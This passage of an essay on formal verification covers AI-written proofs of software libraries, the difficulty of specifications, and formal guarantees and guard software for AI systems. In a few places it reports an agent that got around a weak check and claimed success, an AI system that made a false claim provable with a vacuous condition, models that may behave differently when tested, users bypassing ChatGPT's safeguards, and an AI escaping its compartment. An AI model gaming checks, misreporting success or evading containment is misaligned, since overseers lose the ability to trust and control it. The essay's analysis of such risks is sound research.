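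Amazon has also hidden proof inside ordinary tools. A customer who stores files in its cloud writes a policy for who may read them, and may want to be sure that nobody outside the company can. A tool can translate the policy into a formula and search for an outside request that it would allow. If no such request exists, the customer has a proof without having written any logic. The search uses an SMT solver, a program like the SAT solvers that railways use, but one that also handles numbers and text. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, who helped create the solver cvc5, says that Amazon's production systems call cvc5 billions of times a day. In 2000, the computer scientist John Rushby had suggested that formal tools might spread by being hidden in this way.

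So companies can adopt formal methods without a legal duty or a customer's demand, if a fault would cost them enough. Intel and Amazon had components that millions of people relied on, with clear and fairly stable requirements, which are the conditions Brugger's interviewees named. A company that redesigns its booking website every few months meets few of them. For most software, then, refusing proof was probably a sound decision and not just ignorance or habit. But that decision depended on the price of proof, which AI has cut sharply.

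### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. They began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library.

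A fuzz test can show that the library survives one input, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected outcome as a theorem about all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

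Nobody had to work out what each library was for, because the tests already contained a specification. Some of these specifications cover more than crashes. If a test asserted that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, the theorem covers that too. Without such an assertion, a library that always returned the wrong answer could still satisfy the theorem.

The proofs are about the compiled programs. Claude wrote them in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while Keles writes of a billion lines. Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points.

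Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. For some libraries, the theorem therefore applies to the patched version rather than the one people had been using. Anthropic published the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and invited others to check the work.

The theorems hold for a model of a computer that runs Linux on a RISC-V processor, has a fixed amount of memory and does one task at a time. Anthropic and Theorem pointed out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Most people also run them with a different version of the C library, the basic code that nearly every program uses.

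Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the usual setting is. On RISC-V, the simple C library compares two pieces of text in 14 instructions, with 4 branches. On the x86 processor that Leip's team used, the standard Linux library takes 316 instructions, with 45 jumps. The team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, started in mid-September and by the end of October had a proof covering a complete run of one such program. The theorem assumes one specific model of processor and does not rule out the program getting stuck or crashing during start-up. Zellic sells security reviews, so it has an interest in the method, but it published the model and proofs for others to examine.

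Google DeepMind chose a target with a more demanding specification, the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. This establishes much more about security than a no-crash theorem would, because a program that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted. The proof covers a small program that sets up sessions and exchanges messages between two people. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it does not cover all of Signal's library, and puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines.

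### What a proof costs now

Ho and colleagues estimate that AI agents can verify cryptographic code from scratch for a few dollars per line, though the cost varies widely with the algorithm and the AI model. Their agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, the 25 person-years spent on seL4 cost about $430 per line of C. The seL4 figure also includes design and new research, but that can't explain all of a roughly hundredfold gap.

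A cryptographic library used in Signal allows a closer comparison. Its developers spent five months verifying it with a team of three. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that built a new proof of the same library without changing any of the code that runs. However, the system started with the specifications of the main functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts, and its proof omits the faster versions of some routines, which use special processor instructions.

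Theorem's *lf-lean* reports an even larger saving of effort. AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with verification, with about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years to do it themselves, or roughly 300 times as much. This comparison favors AI, because somebody had already stated everything precisely in Rocq.

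Companies also need fewer experts, though they still need some. An experienced engineer describes an earlier stage in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, when Claude could complete many difficult steps but needed a person to manage the project. By autumn 2026, agents were producing proofs far longer than any person could write, but Zellic still paired them with experts, who had to choose the model of the machine and decide which theorems were worth proving.

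Awkward tools, such as those that frustrated the BAE Systems engineers, are less of a problem when an agent uses them, but they still have to be sound. For example, *who watches the watchers* recounts how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow. No theorem about zlib would have revealed it, because the bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

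Frequent changes should also become less of an obstacle. If an agent can rebuild a proof in days, a company no longer has to avoid changing its code to keep its proof. Proofs about compiled programs need rebuilding more often, since a new compiler version can alter the machine code even if the source hasn't changed. This is still a forecast, because none of these projects has published figures for keeping a proof up to date over several years of normal development.

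### Who decides what to prove?

Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, two engineers at the company Runtime Verification published *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). They argue that proofs have become easy to produce, and that the main difficulty is now choosing the specification and building a faithful model. They accept that AI finds real bugs through proofs, and cite a developer at Anthropic who got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts.

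Before proving anything about a queue that several tasks use at once, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether memory can run out, and which operations another task may interrupt. A proof checker will accept a proof based on any of these choices.

AI agents often choose a specification that doesn't match the system's code. Researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd, a system that keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

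Another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples shows how a false statement can become provable. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that the answer is 51 and asked it to write the claim in Lean. The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem applies to nothing and any answer can be proved, including 51. In a separate study of graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of an agent's statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

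Runtime Verification sells help with specifications and models, so the argument suits its business, but people who build proved software with AI have met the same problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK. One encoding routine was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. A program mixed up the order in a calculation of secret keys, and every proof obligation was still proved. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success.

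The bottleneck is less serious when a suitable specification already exists. "It must not crash" applies to almost any program, and Anthropic and Theorem could use it 239 times. Cryptography has published standards that experts have already debated. Most other programs have no complete description except their code.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, tried to work from code in this way. The Python language has a manual but no precise definition, and in practice it is defined by what the program CPython does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or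 corrupt its memory.

Such tests are a sensible guard against the Etcd mistake, but a copy could still differ from the original on some untested input, and the proofs are about the copies. Even with an exact copy, people have to decide what Python should do in cases its designers never considered.

Keles thinks some software has no specification worth proving it against. A database can have a precise one, but a user interface depends on taste and on what users want. Engineers can still prove particular things about an interface, for instance that it never displays another customer's account. To judge the rest, they will still have to watch people use it.

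Specification was always an expense, but at Roissy and Airbus it was one among many. When an agent can do the proof for a few dollars a line, specification becomes most of the remaining cost. That makes the obstacle smaller for a library with a published standard, but leaves it nearly unchanged for a company whose managers cannot agree on what its program should do.

### Will anyone ask for it?

The demand for proofs does not yet appear to come from customers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose their own targets and did not need to sell the results to the libraries' maintainers. Gavran points to a sharp rise in web searches for formal verification and argues that if AI makes writing programs very fast, companies will have to look for further gains in checking them. Several new companies now sell such checks. Latent Space quotes Barrett, who co-founded one of them, as saying that the checks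 have an advantage over tests because a tester never knows whether there is one more fault to find. That is a good argument, but six of Brugger's 29 interviewees said that persuading non-experts of the value of verification can be difficult.

Liability is changing for reasons that have little to do with proof. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective program will be able to claim compensation without showing that its maker was negligent. A maker can defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That will be harder to argue about a memory error if an AI agent could have found it in a few days. The directive does not cover a business's lost profits, so it does not change who bears much of the cost of ordinary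 software faults.

The strongest new pressure on industry to use proofs may come from attackers. Hoare thought companies could often leave rare bugs alone. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit such bugs, and that this makes the usual defences inadequate. Anthropic sells the AI that writes the proofs, so it has an interest in this argument, but the bugs that Claude found in heavily fuzzed libraries support it.

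## How far does this record apply to AI systems?

The libraries that Claude verified for Anthropic are ordinary programs, but some researchers want similar guarantees about AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass very strict certification, and they expect some AI systems to become at least as dangerous. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, and that tests alone should not be enough.

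Some of their arguments against relying on tests were also made about flight software. They add that people will deliberately look for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, and that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

One of their examples shows that even a long test can establish little. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But by the rule of three, 95% confidence in that rate would take about three million miles without an intervention. The result would also hold only while traffic stayed the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them.

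### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a guarantee should have three parts. Each has a counterpart in the proofs that engineers wrote for metros.

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in a metro |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system affects its surroundings | The Event-B model of where trains really are and what detectors report |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Two trains never occupy the same section |
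| Verifier | Produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the model | The provers and the checks on their rules |

The certificate can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible, which is useful when engineers are unsure how the world works. Suppose they have two models of a power grid, and an AI controller's yearly chance of causing a blackout is 10⁻⁷ under one and 10⁻⁵ under the other. If they think the first model is 90% likely to be right, the overall chance is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in a million. If they have no basis for the 90%, they can only promise a limit of 10⁻⁵. If both models leave out the same danger, neither figure is a reliable limit.

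Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. A model of a metro comes close to this, because trains can only move along the track. For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant effects include whatever people do with its answers.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no such guarantee is likely soon for the threats that matter most. The essay begins with the objection that Fetzer and Smith raised in the 1980s, that a proof is about symbols, not the world. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software, but the tool proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis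 attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate only from about 50% to 60%.

Dickson then asks what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. The proof would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A full-body simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain.

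These comparisons assume that a model has to be exact, but engineers don't simulate every atom in a bridge. They assume that the steel is weaker and the load heavier than they expect, and if the bridge stands in that model, they have good reason to think the real one will too. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a success for this approach, because about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory has brought the rate below 0.4%. Dickson would call such figures estimates, not guarantees. But Dalrymple and colleagues ask for, among other things, a limit on the probability of failure, so Dickson is wrong to treat their proposal as mainly a promise of zero failures.

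The difficulty of writing the specification is harder to overcome. In the discussion that followed Dickson's essay, one reader gave the example of a program that controls two motors. A programmer can prove that the program never runs them in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that depends on every other system the program might reach, including faults nobody has found, and not just on the program's own behaviour.

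Proving a narrower property can avoid this problem. Another reader objected that nobody needs to simulate a human body to stop a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens. Engineers could prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a list. A biologist would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from it.

Even this much isn't possible for misinformation. As Dickson notes, a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so the same file can be harmless in one message and harmful in another. Ordinary programs often lack specifications too, as Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues, but their owners can usually state some properties that matter.

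RESI, a research institute that aims to make superintelligence "safe by design", is encouraged by cryptography, where researchers turned vague ideas of security into precise definitions. Cryptography is a fair precedent for some properties. But cryptographers can define an attack by what the attacker sees and the attacker's computing power, whereas harm to a person depends on facts about that person's life that no designer can list.

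### What researchers have proved about neural networks

The other difficulty is how people make AI systems. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights, which can number in the billions, until the network does well on examples. No one writes an abstract design and refines it in steps, as engineers do with the B method, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

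This rules out refinement, but not proof. RATP's engineers check safety properties of finished code that suppliers wrote without any proof in mind, and researchers can treat a finished network in the same way. A tiny network shows how. It has one input, x, and two units. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −x. The network adds the two:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

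Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. A simple static analysis finds that each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so it can only prove that y is at most 2. A more careful tool considers two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and y equals x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1. But each additional unit can double the number of cases.

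The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers trained 45 small networks to reproduce a table of advice, which reduced the storage needed from more than two gigabytes to less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units of the kind in the example, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues adapted an SMT solver to split a unit into cases only when necessary. They proved, for instance, that most of the networks never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs for which one network violated a property it was meant to have.

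ACAS Xu suited proof unusually well. Its five inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could state a requirement in a line or two. Even so, the proofs covered only the system's advice. They did not show that two aircraft would stay apart, which also depends on the sensors, the wind and what the other aircraft does.

Verifiers have since handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but the properties they prove have become weaker. Nobody can write a formula that specifies which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel in a particular photograph changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers only that photograph and its near copies, and it can hold even when the answer is wrong, such as when the network classifies a pedestrian as a lamp post.

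The network that people verify can also differ from the one they run. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format, and verify the exported version, which may behave slightly differently. Verifiers may also reason about exact numbers where the running network rounds them. The two versions of VIPER's block model left a similar gap. *TorchLean* (2026) closes part of the gap for neural networks by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition both to run it and to prove things about it. It does this for classifiers, networks that solve physics equations, and a small neural controller.

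No one has proved anything comparable about the general behaviour of a large language model, but researchers certify some narrower properties. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented certificates for secure code generation and for the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks give. Readers need to know which conversations such a certificate covers, because people who want to misuse a model will look for ones it doesn't. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues recommend combining several formal techniques, since each has limitations.

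### How certifiers treat machine learning

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, fits neural networks badly. The code that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions, so it can easily pass the standard's checks on requirements and test coverage. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, which those checks were not designed to assess.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has responded with what it calls learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers to justify their choice of training data, show that the data cover the network's operating conditions, and test how well the network handles data it hasn't seen. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and the network must stop learning before it enters service. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI. In its 2024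 roadmap, the FAA also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in use, and it prefers to begin with applications where failure would do less harm.

Under these rules, the training data take over part of the role of a specification, so the old question of whether the specification is right now applies to the data too. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the need for better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap. A missing condition, such as snow at dusk, is much harder to notice in millions of photographs than in a specification, where it may fit on one line.

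Railways have been more cautious. The old software standard, EN 50128, marked the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at every safety level above the lowest. Its successor includes guidance on AI, but that guidance does not provide a way to certify a neural network that prevents collisions.

Where no standard fits, developers tend to use an assurance case, which Diemert and colleagues describe as especially useful for new kinds of system, including driverless cars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence among several, alongside expert judgement, and raises the question of whether the verified model corresponds to the system people use. Methods for putting a number on overall confidence call for caution. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing the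 published examples of these methods and found some of the results implausible.

### Proving the software around an AI system

Much of this difficulty disappears if engineers prove the conventional software around an AI system and leave the AI unproved. Suppose an AI drives a train, and a separate program, the guard, can apply the emergency brake. Let v be the train's speed in metres per second, d the distance in metres to the point it must not pass, and b the braking rate. The train can still stop in time if

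v²/(2b) ≤ d

The invariant is that the train can always stop within the distance it has left, d. Once a second, the guard checks whether this would still be true if the AI accelerated as hard as possible until the next check, and brakes only if it would not. At 20 metres per second, with acceleration and braking both at 1 metre per second squared, the train could cover 20.5 metres in the next second and reach 21 metres per second. It would then need 220.5 metres to stop, so the guard brakes if d is less than 241 metres. Braking preserves the invariant because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the train moves forward.

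The proof leaves out the delay before the brakes act, which a proof for a real system would have to include. But it assumes nothing about how the AI chooses its commands, so it would hold even if they were random. Siemens's metro systems divide the work in the same way.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that classical assurance favours such guards because it requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely. They cannot understand a neural network that well, so they should rely on it as little as possible. The main weakness the paper identifies is that a guard may itself need a neural network. The guard on the train gets d from the signalling system, but a guard on a car would need the distance to the nearest pedestrian, which would probably have to come from another neural network.

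An AI system that works only with software has no brakes, but engineers can restrict what it is able to reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests several properties that verified software could enforce:

- an AI agent cannot send more than a set amount of data to outside networks;
- agents that share a machine can pass information to one another only at a limited rate;
- the log of what an agent did is complete, and nobody has altered it.

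The limit on outgoing data would make it harder to steal a model. If its weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying them out would take 1,000 days. Engineers can write this specification without defining harm. But a gigabyte could also hold a great many emails, and the proof would not cover their contents.

The best historical evidence for this approach comes from DARPA's helicopter, where attackers could not get out of the camera software's compartment. An AI system trying to escape its own compartment would be in much the same position. However, the camera software needed little contact with anything else, whereas people use AI agents because they can send messages, change code and spend money. Each permission that makes an agent more useful also allows an action that the compartment would otherwise prevent.

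### A programme that changed course

The British research agency ARIA has tried both approaches. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, started its Safeguarded AI programme, which was meant to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. The programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

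In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme redirected the £18 million for specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

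Neither document says the critics were right about the gatekeeper, and the revised plan still includes a later move to physical systems with neural controllers. But the programme has begun with the kind of software for which proof has worked before, and both documents cite DARPA's helicopter programme as evidence that it can be done.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that ARIA now funds. Keystone's researchers want to prove properties of the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in that software could leak one customer's queries to another on the same processor, or shut down a service that hospitals and governments depend on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends formal methods for critical components of data centres that run AI models, along with minimal features, fixed software and few outside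 connections. In August 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) asked specialists how formal methods could set guaranteed boundaries on AI in critical infrastructure.

Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark had made some of the claims that Dickson criticised, described a similar aim in his reply. He wanted software, cryptography and hardware that AI systems could not break into. A standard theorem shows that no method can verify every program, but he argued that engineers only need to verify the ones they have designed to be verifiable. That argument works for a firewall but doesn't help with a language model, which nobody designed to be verifiable. NIST (2026) uses its own proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to argue that people should keep monitoring and updating the security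 of AI systems after release.

### Which use does the record support?

The record supports proving the software around an AI system correct. Kernels, compilers, cryptography and emergency-braking software have short or published specifications, and engineers have already proved examples of each correct. These proofs become more valuable as AI gets better at finding bugs, and AI agents have greatly reduced the work needed to produce them.

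The record supports only narrow claims about the behaviour of the AI itself. Proofs are feasible for small networks with meaningful inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. A general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm is closer to the missile defence that Parnas rejected in 1985, because nobody can write down in advance what the system has to recognise. Making proofs easier to produce does not remove that obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that tests can't provide such a guarantee, but this doesn't show that a proof could provide it.

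Proving the infrastructure around an AI system correct will not be enough if the system can do damage through channels people deliberately left open. When a reader pointed out to Omohundro that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term solution would require every AI to run on a single proved infrastructure. By comparison, RATP could not keep a requirement for proof even in the contracts for its own metro lines.
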